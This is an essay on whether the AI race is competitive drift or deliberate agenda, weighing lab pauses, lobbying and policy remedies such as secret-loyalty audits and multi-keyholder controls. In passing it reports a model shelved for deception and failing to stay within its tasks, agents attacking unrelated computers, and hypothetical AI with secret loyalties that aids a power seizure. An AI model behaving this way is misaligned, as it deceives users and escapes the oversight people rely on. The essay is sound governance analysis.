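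The records are also incomplete. Governments chose what to publish after the First World War, bombing destroyed much of the German army's archive in 1945, and some historians suspect that one of the chancellor's advisers later rewrote his diary entries for July 1914. Even so, historians have used the archives to rule out some explanations, including the claim that German leaders had no idea their support for Austria-Hungary might lead to a European war.

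### What carries over to AI

When several AI companies buy as many chips as they can or shorten their safety tests, each may be responding to the others, so the similarity is not evidence of a common plan. An analyst should look for behaviour that competition would not produce, and should not count several effects of the same competition as separate clues. Having few companies at the frontier makes secret coordination easier but also makes innocent imitation more likely.

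The idea of costly signals also applies to AI companies. A company gives up very little by publishing a safety promise it can withdraw at any time, so one with a hidden agenda would make the same promise. If a company let independent inspectors search its models for secret loyalties, with the power to stop a release, it would lose some time and perhaps some trade secrets if it were honest, but it could be ruined if it had hidden such a loyalty. This signal is useful only if the inspectors are likely to detect tampering, because a company that expected them to miss it would readily agree to the inspection.

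Jervis's distinction between offensive and defensive weapons is less helpful. An AI system that finds weaknesses in its owner's computer network can find them in someone else's, and the same chips can train a medical model or a weapon. What a company or country builds may therefore reveal little about its intentions.

Courts also have powers that most people who study AI companies lack. Once a case passes the *Twombly* test, a judge can order a company to produce internal emails and make its executives testify under oath. Prosecutors can also offer leniency to the first conspirator who confesses. Outside a lawsuit or official investigation, analysts depend on leaks and on what companies choose to publish. An outsider's failure to find incriminating documents is therefore weaker evidence of innocence than a court's. The history of 1914 suggests that even much better access might not settle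 what the companies intended.

The legal question is also narrower than the question about power. The ban on price-fixing agreements does not cover a firm that acts alone, whatever it is trying to achieve, although other rules deal with monopolies. If three AI companies each planned to take control of the economy without consulting the others, each would have a deliberate agenda even though they had no agreement. Clearing companies of conspiracy therefore does not show that their behaviour is competitive drift.

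Finally, courts' standards of proof are designed for deciding who should pay damages or go to prison. A plaintiff must show that a conspiracy is more likely than not to win damages, but a precaution can be worthwhile at much lower odds. Suppose an inspection costs $1 billion and would prevent $100 billion of harm if a company were planning to seize power. The inspection would be worth the money if the chance of such a plan were above 1 per cent.

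## Is the race to build advanced AI itself drift or agenda?

The leading AI companies say openly that they intend to build very powerful AI. Several are doing so as fast as they can while warning that the result could be catastrophic, and people disagree about whether anyone wants the race to happen this way. A company can aim to build advanced AI without wanting to race for it, just as a country can want security without wanting an arms race. Wanting to win the race also doesn't imply wanting the public to lose power afterwards.

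### Four accounts of the race

In 2025 three former researchers at Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, started a company called Mechanize to automate jobs. According to Fortune, the head of the protest group PauseAI US called one of them a traitor. Mechanize later explained its reasons in *The Future of AI is Already Written* (2025), which argues that people discover technologies more than they choose them. As evidence, it notes that inventors have often arrived at the same device independently at nearly the same time, and that societies with no contact between them each developed farming, cities and writing. It also argues that somebody will build AI that can do a whole job, because such AI is worth far more than AI that helps a worker. On this view, a company can only decide whether to speed up the change or leave it to others. This goes further than Dafoe's theory, which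 leaves people plenty of freedom over a few years.

*The Compendium*, by Leahy, Alfour and colleagues, instead attributes the race mainly to belief. It argues that "ideologically motivated companies" are racing to build AI smarter than humans, that big technology firms already back them, and that governments are starting to join in. The main drivers are people it calls utopists, who want to build superintelligence to bring about the future they prefer. Others are in the race for profit or because everyone else is.

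The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres also blame beliefs, but different ones. According to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, in 2024 they traced the goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to seven interlocking ideologies. They call the bundle TESCREAL, an acronym that starts with transhumanism (the hope of enhancing human beings through technology) and ends with longtermism (which gives great weight to future generations). Leahy and colleagues think superintelligence could kill everyone, but Gebru and Torres regard such warnings as part of the same ideology and as a distraction from the harm that AI already does.

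The bundle of ideologies that Gebru and Torres describe can't by itself explain why anyone builds advanced AI, because it leads some people to build it and others to campaign against it. The magazine Prospect describes a quarrel between "doomers", who fear advanced AI, and "accelerationists", who think we owe it to future generations to hurry. Gebru and Torres place both camps in the same tradition.

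In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh separated the dangers of a real AI race from the dangers of talking as if there were one. They warned that such talk can make a country feel insecure and push it into racing. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence for the common American belief that China's government was racing to superintelligence.

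Other critics begin with money and power. Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin* points out that companies already continue risky activities that the public wants them to stop. An AI model powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably also be the most valuable thing in the world, so unplugging it might be harder than unplugging the New York Stock Exchange. This account covers both competitive drift, as when a firm builds AI because its shareholders expect growth, and deliberate agendas, as when a firm wants to dominate the market or its regulators.

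| Account | How the race began | What keeps it going | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-inevitable technology | Advanced AI became technically possible | Anyone who stops loses to someone who continues | Capable companies leave a profitable opening unused for years |
| Committed believers | People who expected superintelligence founded labs before there was a market | Their conviction and their influence over staff and investors | The race goes on at the same speed after the believers leave |
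| Race talk | People expected a race and acted on the expectation | Each side keeps warning about the other | Rivals go on racing after learning that the other side isn't |
| Market and political power | Firms saw a market worth dominating | Profit and influence over the rules | Firms give up large profits, or support rules that weaken them |

### How the race began

People who only wanted to get rich had easier ways to do it than founding DeepMind or OpenAI. When Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, hardly anyone was making money from attempts at general-purpose AI. Legg had written a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote in a blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and he helped to found OpenAI before the end of the year. OpenAI was a non-profit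 with no product, and in their emails its founders dwelt on the danger of Google developing such intelligence first.

Brockman's private notes from 2017, an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, include a question about what would get him to $1 billion. A founder can want both a safe future and a fortune, and the notes don't show which Brockman would have given up for the other. Legum (2026), in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*, reports that Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early days and that its for-profit arm has since raised tens of billions.

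OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI has not publicly invoked the clause. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI wants to win, because it decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough to qualify.

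Herbst (2026), in *The Clause That Can't Fire*, argues that the AI companies are more frightened than ever and that none can stop, because of how their founders set them up. Founding terms may well make stopping harder. But OpenAI has changed more basic terms, including its original non-profit structure, so its leaders can probably escape such terms when they want to.

Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Its strategy was what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which a careful company pulls its rivals towards better practices. He says this doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He also acknowledges that a company has the most influence over its rivals when it is ahead, but that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

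Anthropic made a more commercial argument to investors. In a 2023 fundraising document obtained by TechCrunch, it suggested that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Pitching investors on a lasting lead over competitors is hard to reconcile with a purely reluctant entry into the race, although fundraisers exaggerate and a company may need money for a mission it sincerely believes in.

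Of the four accounts, the one based on belief fits the founding record best on the whole, followed closely by the one based on fear of rivals. The record doesn't show whether the race would have begun without the believers. Google, Facebook and other companies were already spending heavily on machine learning for search, advertising and translation. In 2017 researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and tested it mainly on translation. Much of the technology was therefore already being developed for other purposes, though without the believers the attempt to turn it into superintelligence might have started later.

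How much one group matters depends on how many others are trying. Suppose each group has a 20 per cent chance of making a breakthrough in any year, independently of the rest. With two groups, the average wait is about 2.8 years, rising to 5 years if one gives up. With five groups, the average wait is about 1.5 years, and losing one adds only two and a half months. DeepMind and OpenAI may have been hard to replace when they started and may be much easier to replace now. These invented figures leave out the effect of the early groups' success in drawing others in, which made those groups matter more.

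### What keeps it going

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, companies that had shown little interest in superintelligence began spending enormous sums on chatbots and the chips to run them. Customers and investors now pay for most of the race. If everyone who believed in superintelligence resigned, the remaining staff would still have products to sell and competitors to worry about, though they might be less keen to build AI that improves itself.

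Belief still matters inside the companies. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) summarises a Washington Post article on how Amodei leads the workforce through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks that people there jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". But people who expect superintelligence soon don't necessarily want to hurry. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of AI development.

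In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) then called on the whole industry to slow down, because AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next AI and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang had dissented two days earlier. His company, Nvidia, sells chips to much of the industry and so profits from a fast race whoever wins it.

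If the four chief executives who say they favour slowing down mean it, their companies are racing largely because each fears the others will. The present speed would then be competitive drift, because nobody would be aiming at it. But a chief executive loses very little by agreeing in public. Amodei adds that companies can't arrange everything among themselves, because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support. That is true, but it also gives a company that prefers to race a respectable reason to continue.

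The case that America and China are racing to build advanced AI is stronger now than it was in 2018, since Chinese models are close behind American ones. But a Chinese company may follow closely because copying the leader is cheaper than leading, whatever its government wants. America has also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. Governments that can agree on a hotline may be able to agree on more than talk of a race suggests, although the hotline itself doesn't slow AI development.

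Insiders also disagree with Mechanize about how much anyone can choose. *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the view of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that researchers can steer progress and have so far steered it largely towards AI that improves itself. Pachocki also expects OpenAI to hold back further scaling when necessary but thinks it can't manage the danger alone. If he is right, particular people are choosing the direction of research as well as its speed. Competition may reward their choice, but even a technology that somebody was bound to build eventually could have been built in a safer form.

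### Lobbying and elections

A firm that wants to dominate a market benefits from friendly rules, so political spending is a natural place to look for an agenda. Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent roughly $3 million each. Election spending is larger. Leading the Future, a political group, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and, as an individual donor, Greg Brockman. The group wants one national policy instead of separate state laws, and it campaigned against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored an AI safety bill. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own political groups. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards.

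This spending is strong evidence that the companies, or people who run them, want to influence the rules. It is much weaker evidence that they want to escape control altogether, because firms in most large industries lobby. Some of the money also funds efforts that oppose those funded by the rest, which makes a common plan unlikely.

Competition doesn't fully explain the spending either. Weaker state laws would help every AI company, including those that gave nothing, so a firm that cared only about beating its rivals might let others pay. Donors who pay anyway probably want the laws themselves to change. They may think fifty sets of rules would hold back a useful technology, or they may prefer to have no effective rules at all.

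Support for regulation is just as ambiguous. A draft federal bill from Anthropic leaked in the autumn of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the FRONTIER Act, which it closely resembled. It would also have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz doubted it was better than passing nothing. An analyst can learn more from such clauses than from the amount a company spends. A company that wanted to entrench itself might ask for expensive tests that hurt smaller firms, but it would have little reason to give a regulator the power to stop its own work. In November Amodei proposed letting the government block a dangerous model's release, as well as its training or use inside a company. Using money and political favours to get that clause into law would be better evidence of Anthropic's aims than proposing it.

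Some planning concerns the politics of a future disaster. Herbst relays an October report by Axios that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies expect a large cyberattack or similar event to turn the public against AI. They reportedly think Congress can't pass regulation now, so they are briefing its members to shape the rules that would follow such an event. OpenAI replied that its exercises cover a range of scenarios and that it treats none as inevitable. The briefings are deliberate, but their aim may only be to keep the companies in business.

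### Restraint under competition

Anthropic promised in 2023 that it would pause training if its safeguards did not keep up with its models. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping while competitors pressed ahead would not help anyone. OpenAI had said in April 2025 that it might relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The two companies moved in the same direction under different leaders, some of whom had parted on bad terms. By the substitution test, this points to competition. But Anthropic acted on an untested prediction about its rivals, and it chose to drop the promise before it had to forgo a model to keep it.

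Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short in alignment tests, where it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its tasks. A company in a close race can evidently hold back a model that is nearly ready. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to do so, since few customers want an assistant that deceives them, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Anyone who needed a strong model in the meantime could buy one from a competitor. The decision is therefore good evidence that OpenAI could choose to wait a month or two, but poor evidence that it would accept a lasting disadvantage.

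Anthropic's six-week delay is a harder case. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft before it began pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei called the delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

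Lifland estimates the likely effect on the field at two to three days, which is tiny by comparison. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop later ones. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect if Anthropic keeps doing it, because the wait recurs with every model. By Lifland's estimate, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

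In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same forecasting model and found that the 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. Even a 60-day wait would postpone it by only about four months, because researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The two estimates agree, but this adds little confidence because any error in the forecasting model affects both. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

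None of these estimates shows how replaceable Anthropic is, but the market's response to the delay offers some evidence of how much choice the company has. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on news of the six-week delay. One morning's price is weak evidence, and investors may have been reacting to something else. But if shareholders will tolerate such a delay, the company has more freedom than its leaders' talk of competitive pressure implies. The delay would then also be weaker evidence of good intentions, because a company that cared only about its share price might have announced the same thing.

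Readers of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the pause was real. One suggested that Anthropic might have finished a round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another thought that a false claim made so publicly would prompt a whistleblower to come forward.

A third reader defended Anthropic's refusal to stop altogether. If advanced AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well when Anthropic builds it and a 60 per cent chance when anyone else does, the reader argued, quitting is a bad bet. The argument depends on how Anthropic affects other developers. If it has a one-in-three chance of finishing first, staying raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60 to about 67 per cent. But if its departure slowed the race enough to raise the others' chance to 70 per cent, Anthropic would do more good by leaving. If its example makes the others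 more careful, as Amodei believes, the case for staying is stronger than these figures suggest.

### Handing decisions to AI

The most far-reaching accusation against AI builders is that some of them want people to give up control. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported on 25 November that many at Anthropic shared such a view. People familiar with internal discussions described a consensus among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also mentioned a product slide from several years earlier, revealed through litigation, that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

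The remarks by Amodei that Mills collected are narrower. He told the *New York Times* in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He has also imagined AI systems that direct scientific research or distribute resources according to values derived from human ones. But he has said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

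Amodei said the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He accused Axios of blurring the difference between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei did not address his previous remarks on the topic.

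The evidence for an agenda here is weak. Anonymous accounts of what some employees think do not establish company policy, and an old slide may be one person's joke or sales pitch. Amodei's distinction is also real, since someone can want AI to drive cars without wanting it to write laws. But the distinction offers less protection against drift. Thousands of separate decisions to let AI complete a task could together leave people with little to govern, as Kulveit and colleagues warn, even if everyone who made those decisions believed in democracy.

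The same applies to Amodei's critics. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that we should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman called a gradual handover a terrible idea. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" while they built much the same products. Both sides have a commercial interest in criticising each other. Whatever their motives, companies that condemn a handover can still help cause one.

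Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience in October that the industry largely accepts a future in which machines replace people as the driving force of society, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He thinks many people in the industry accept this future because they consider it inevitable, not because they want it. For them, the loss of human control would be a foreseen side effect. Ball told Axios that some people do welcome it. Anyone among them who works to bring it about has a deliberate agenda. Expecting this future may also help to bring it about, much as Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared that talk of a race could help to cause one, because people rarely organise against something they think they can't prevent.

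### The missing evidence

Outsiders have no records comparable to OpenAI's early emails for Anthropic, DeepMind or the Chinese companies. It would help to know whether Anthropic's leaders tried to arrange a joint pause before they decided in February that pausing alone was useless. If other companies refused, competition would explain the decision well. If Anthropic's leaders never asked, they gave up on a joint pause without finding out whether it was possible.

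Records of how Anthropic used its chips between November and January could settle whether the delay was real. Amodei says the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders whose access is close to an employee's. If Anthropic lets them publish their findings, they could report whether the chips went to safety research, to other products or to the same work under another name.

Nobody has tested the claim that the companies would slow down together. Their leaders have said they favour it, but no government has offered them a binding agreement with inspections. A company that found reasons to reject a fair agreement would look much more like it wanted to race. China's intentions are also untested. Lifland wants America to pause first, to convince Beijing that it is serious, and then negotiate, while Amodei considers a pause infeasible. Neither can point to a serious offer that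 China has accepted or refused.

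## Which policies fit which diagnosis?

Governments may have to act before they know whether AI companies would accept a fair agreement, or what the people running those companies want. They can still ask what each policy would achieve under each diagnosis. Countering competitive drift requires changing every competitor's incentives, while countering a deliberate agenda requires making the plan harder to carry out or hide. Some policies do both, but others reduce the danger from one cause and increase it from the other.

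### Changing what pays for everyone

A binding rule, like the fine in the two-lab game, works against drift if it covers every competitor and breaking it costs more than it earns. Legislators can easily set the fine too low. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a US bill on the most advanced AI models, would have fined companies up to $1 million a day for each violation, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A company that earned an extra $3 million a day by releasing a model early could pay that fine for one violation and still profit.

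The main weakness of common rules is that they may not reach foreign competitors. A regulator also needs enough staff and equipment to enforce them. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a requirement to test models before release is effective only if the testing agency can keep up with every new release.

A verified joint slowdown addresses the fear that keeps labs racing, which is that their rivals will race. In the game where both labs would rather go slowly, each lab races if it puts the chance of the other racing above 40 per cent. Suppose each thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the other would secretly break an agreement, but inspectors would catch four in five breaches before the cheat gained anything. The chance of losing to a cheat then falls to 10 per cent, so both go slowly. No company can achieve this alone,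 and Anthropic's delay is likely to hold up the field by only a few days.

Inspectors would need something to measure. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) mentions the option of limiting the share of computing power that companies use for research and development. But counting chips is easier than telling what they are being used for, and a company that halves its research computing while doubling the efficiency of its methods has not slowed down.

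Taxes can make automation less attractive. If a worker costs $60,000 a year and an AI system that does the same job costs $25,000, a tax of more than $35,000 on the system makes the worker cheaper. Like a fine, the tax doesn't reach competitors in other countries, who keep the saving if their own governments don't tax it. Redistribution leaves the competition unchanged but distributes the gains more widely. If AI companies made $2 trillion a year in profit, a quarter of it would give 250 million adults $2,000 each. The main weakness is that people can receive money without power. As Kulveit and colleagues warn, citizens who live on state payments depend on the state. Company shares that people own outright are harder to take away than an annual payment, but a tiny shareholding brings almost no influence over the company.

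Governments could also track how much influence people still have, for instance through labour's share of national income or the proportion of official decisions that people make. This would reveal a slow decline while voters and workers still had enough leverage to respond. Suppose labour's share was falling from 60 per cent by 1.5 percentage points a year, and the remedy took three years to work. To stop the decline before the share reached 50 per cent, a government would have to act by the time it fell to 54.5. However, tracking these figures would not change anyone's incentives, and an official might meet a target for human decisions by having people sign whatever the AI suggests.

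The same problem affects laws that reserve some roles for people, such as judging criminal cases or commanding troops. These laws keep institutions dependent on human cooperation, so they help against plots as well as drift. But people are slower and cost more, so competition pushes employers to keep them in these roles while leaving them little real say. For example, an officer who has to approve 600 AI decisions in an eight-hour shift has 48 seconds for each.

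### Making a seizure harder

Remedies for a deliberate agenda do not require anyone to stop wanting power. In their report for Forethought, Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI models for secret loyalties by examining the models, their training data and their training code. They also want several independent groups to try to make the models misbehave. If three teams each had an independent 40 per cent chance of finding a secret loyalty, the chance that at least one would find it is 78 per cent. If all three used the same method and shared its blind spots, that chance could stay at 40 per cent.

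Passing an audit may be only weak evidence of safety. If a single team with a 40 per cent detection rate finds nothing, someone who put the chance of a secret loyalty at 5 per cent should lower it only to about 3 per cent. Buyers who treated that result as proof of safety might take more risks than they would have without an audit.

Another safeguard is AI that refuses illegal orders, but lawful orders can still help a plotter. Davidson and colleagues imagine an AI project that replaces its senior engineers with a system trained to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for wider ethical limits, but managers argue that these would hurt productivity. The system will then help give the next generation of models a secret loyalty if no law forbids it. In another example, a popular president fills the executive branch with AI that makes only minimal legal checks, and the courts allow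 it under pressure. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to train research systems to refuse to help create secret loyalties, even when the law permits it.

Requiring several people to approve dangerous actions forces a plotter to find accomplices again. Suppose military AI accepts a major change to its instructions only if three out of five keyholders agree, and each has a 10 per cent chance of joining a plot. If they decide independently, the chance that at least three will join is about 0.9 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single keyholder. But the keyholders may not be independent. A president who appoints all five can choose people who will agree, and a company can divide the keys among employees its founder can dismiss.

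Whistleblower protection makes secrets harder to keep by making it less risky to reveal them. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, reported in October that OpenAI had fired three employees, one of whom believed they were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. That is one person's account, but colleagues who believe it may keep quiet even if it is wrong. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* describes an earlier draft bill that would have protected whistleblowers throughout the AI industry, while the summary of the July FRONTIER Act lists no such protection. The main weakness of whistleblower laws is that they need a human witness, and there may not be one if a plotter's only helpers are AI systems.

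Finally, a company can share its strongest AI with outsiders. Legislators, courts, auditors and other companies could then use systems as capable as a plotter's to find hidden loyalties or follow a complicated legal manoeuvre. But AI that can find weaknesses in a network can also help criminals attack it. If 20 organisations had access and each had a 1 per cent chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18 per cent. Davidson and colleagues also want armed forces to buy AI from several suppliers, so that a plotter would have to compromise more than one. This won't help much if all the suppliers build on the same compromised model.

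A leader on the way to seizing power could remove many of these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues accept this but point out that one person can't remove outside oversight or terms of service that the technology itself enforces. They also suggest that some leaders would consider a coup only if they saw a clear opportunity, so safeguards could keep them from planning one. The best time to get powerful people to agree to such limits is before any of them knows who will be able to break the limits.

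### Remedies that miss their target

Replacing a company's chief executive addresses that person's agenda. If competition caused the company's behaviour, the successor will face the same pressure from investors and rivals, and a board that blames the last chief executive for falling behind may choose someone more willing to take risks.

Remedies for drift can also fail against a plotter. A fine deters a company that expects to have to pay it, but someone who expects to control the government next year has little reason to worry about that government's fines. A joint slowdown might help by giving others time to notice the plot, but it also gives the plotter time to prepare.

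Safeguards against seizures of power have little effect on drift. An AI system could pass every audit for secret loyalties, obey every law and refuse any order to help with a coup, and still take over an accountant's job. If millions of equally trustworthy systems took over other people's jobs, people could lose most of their bargaining power without any of the safeguards failing.

Oversight creates a different problem, because it protects the public from companies by giving power to officials. Executive Order 14409 set up a classified government assessment of AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. There is good reason to keep some results secret, since a detailed account of how a model helps build a weapon could itself be dangerous. But if only officials see the results, the public can't tell whether they rejected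 a model because it was dangerous or because its maker refused them a favour. One of the Federation's fellows is working on a proposal to add independent assessment and published criteria for choosing trusted partners.

The July FRONTIER Act was designed to limit this danger. It let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The company could demand a hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive a copy of every order. No federal official could use another power to restrict a model on the same grounds.

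These limits would make it harder for officials to use an emergency as a pretext, but they apply only to emergencies of this kind. The bill would probably not have stopped the Pentagon from excluding Anthropic's products as a supply chain risk, because the Pentagon used a procurement law.

### One project or several?

Merging a country's rival AI projects into one is the clearest example of a remedy that suits one cause and aggravates the other. The government does this in the stories of both Project Prometheus and Project Fortress, and both end badly, but there is a serious case for it. Teams in a single project don't have to cut safety tests to beat each other, and they can delay a model without losing customers to a domestic rival. One site is easier to guard against theft than five. A country that is ahead of its foreign rivals could use part of its lead to work on safety, which is difficult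 for a leading company with domestic competitors close behind. Supporters can add that an elected government has a better claim to control such a dangerous technology than a few chief executives do.

However, a merger removes the people best placed to stop a plot, because nobody outside the project has comparable AI with which to check its systems properly or resist them. Davidson and colleagues think the risk of a coup is significantly higher if there is only one project. They advise governments to avoid centralising AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and to make any central project resistant to coups.

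Merging might not calm the race, because it could replace a contest between companies with one between countries. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, suppose five teams compete, no team knows anyone's capability, the maximum capability μ is 1 and enmity is 0.5. Each team chooses a safety level of 1/(0.5 × 5), or 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the five merge into two national projects and enmity stays at 0.5, both choose complete safety and the risk disappears. But if national rivalry raises enmity to 1, each project chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the risk is 50 per cent, only 10 percentage points lower than before the merger.

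A merger reduces the number of people who might attempt a seizure. If each of five project leaders has a 2 per cent chance of trying, the chance that at least one tries is about 10 per cent. With a single leader it is 2 per cent. On these figures, merging increases the risk of a successful seizure only if an attempt from inside the merged project is more than about five times as likely to succeed. That seems possible, since the other four projects would no longer be there to resist, but opponents of centralisation have to argue for it. They also have to count the officials who would gain access to the project, some of whom might be more tempted to attempt a seizure than the executives they replaced.

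Much of the disagreement depends on whether rivals could slow down together while remaining separate. If inspections can reassure them, a merger does little except create a single project that someone could seize. The case for merging is much stronger if companies refuse inspections, or if foreign spies can steal models from five sites but not from one. Either way, a merger is hard to reverse, because the government would have to rebuild competing teams and the people running the merged project would have strong reasons to object.

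### Who is using how much of what?

Hadshar suggests that transparency about who uses which AI capabilities, and with how much computing power, could help with both causes. For example, a company with a million advanced chips might report each month that it uses 600,000 to serve customers, 300,000 for research and 100,000 for safety testing. An outside auditor could check the report using meters in the company's data centres.

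Audited reports on how a company uses its chips help whether the danger comes from competition or from a deliberate agenda, so nobody has to settle the diagnosis before requiring them. If a report shows that the share of chips used for research hasn't grown, rivals who feared that the company was speeding up have less reason to speed up themselves. If the auditor discovers that 50,000 chips listed as safety testing are instead running a model that only the chief executive's private office can use, the directors can ask why. Requiring routine reports from every company also avoids accusing any one of them, so it is less likely to start a scramble for power than a warning about one company's ambitions.

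Transparency may alert people to a problem without enabling them to do anything about it. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argued that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. They also wanted mandatory independent audits, because companies can limit what voluntary audits examine.

Transparency can also make a race worse. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the danger is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability. Regulators could reduce this problem by publishing what companies spend on safety and showing detailed test results only to inspectors. But the public would then have to trust the inspectors, and people who suspect a plot may specifically need to know about a rival's capabilities.

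Legislators therefore have to decide who sees what information. According to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, the July FRONTIER Act would have exempted assessment reports submitted to the regulator from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets members of the public request government records. The exemption would have kept trade secrets and dangerous technical details confidential, but it would have given officials knowledge that outsiders lack. The bill partly offset this by requiring publication of redacted audit reports. It would also have sent them to state attorneys general who asked to take part, some of whom would belong to the party out of power in Washington.

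### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals containing many of these remedies, but none had become law. Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act in November. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, announced their earlier outline.

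*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The table sorts the bills' main provisions by the cause each provision mostly addresses. Its description of FRONTIER's audits follows the July version.

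| Provision | Bill | Cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government approval before a model's release | MONITOR | Drift | No company can gain by releasing a model before it passes |
| Safety standards set by the government | SAFE | Drift | Cutting corners stops being an advantage if everyone must meet the standard |
| Limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing models | SAFE | Drift | Rivals slow down together |
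| Liability for unintended actions that harm third parties | SAFE | Drift | Carelessness costs the developer money |
| Minimum levels of human oversight | SAFE | Both | Slows automated research and keeps potential witnesses in the building |
| Government evaluators inside companies | SAFE | Both | They may notice either rushed tests or hidden activity |
| Outside organisations that verify companies' safety work | FRONTIER, MONITOR | Both | They can expose shortcuts and, with enough access, tampering |
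| Published safety plans and yearly audits | FRONTIER | Mostly drift | Companies can see whether rivals keep their promises |
| Power to block dangerous models | All three | Both | Officials can stop a reckless release or a model built for a plot |
| Freedom for states to set stronger rules | All three | Mostly agenda | Federal officials can't switch off every safeguard |

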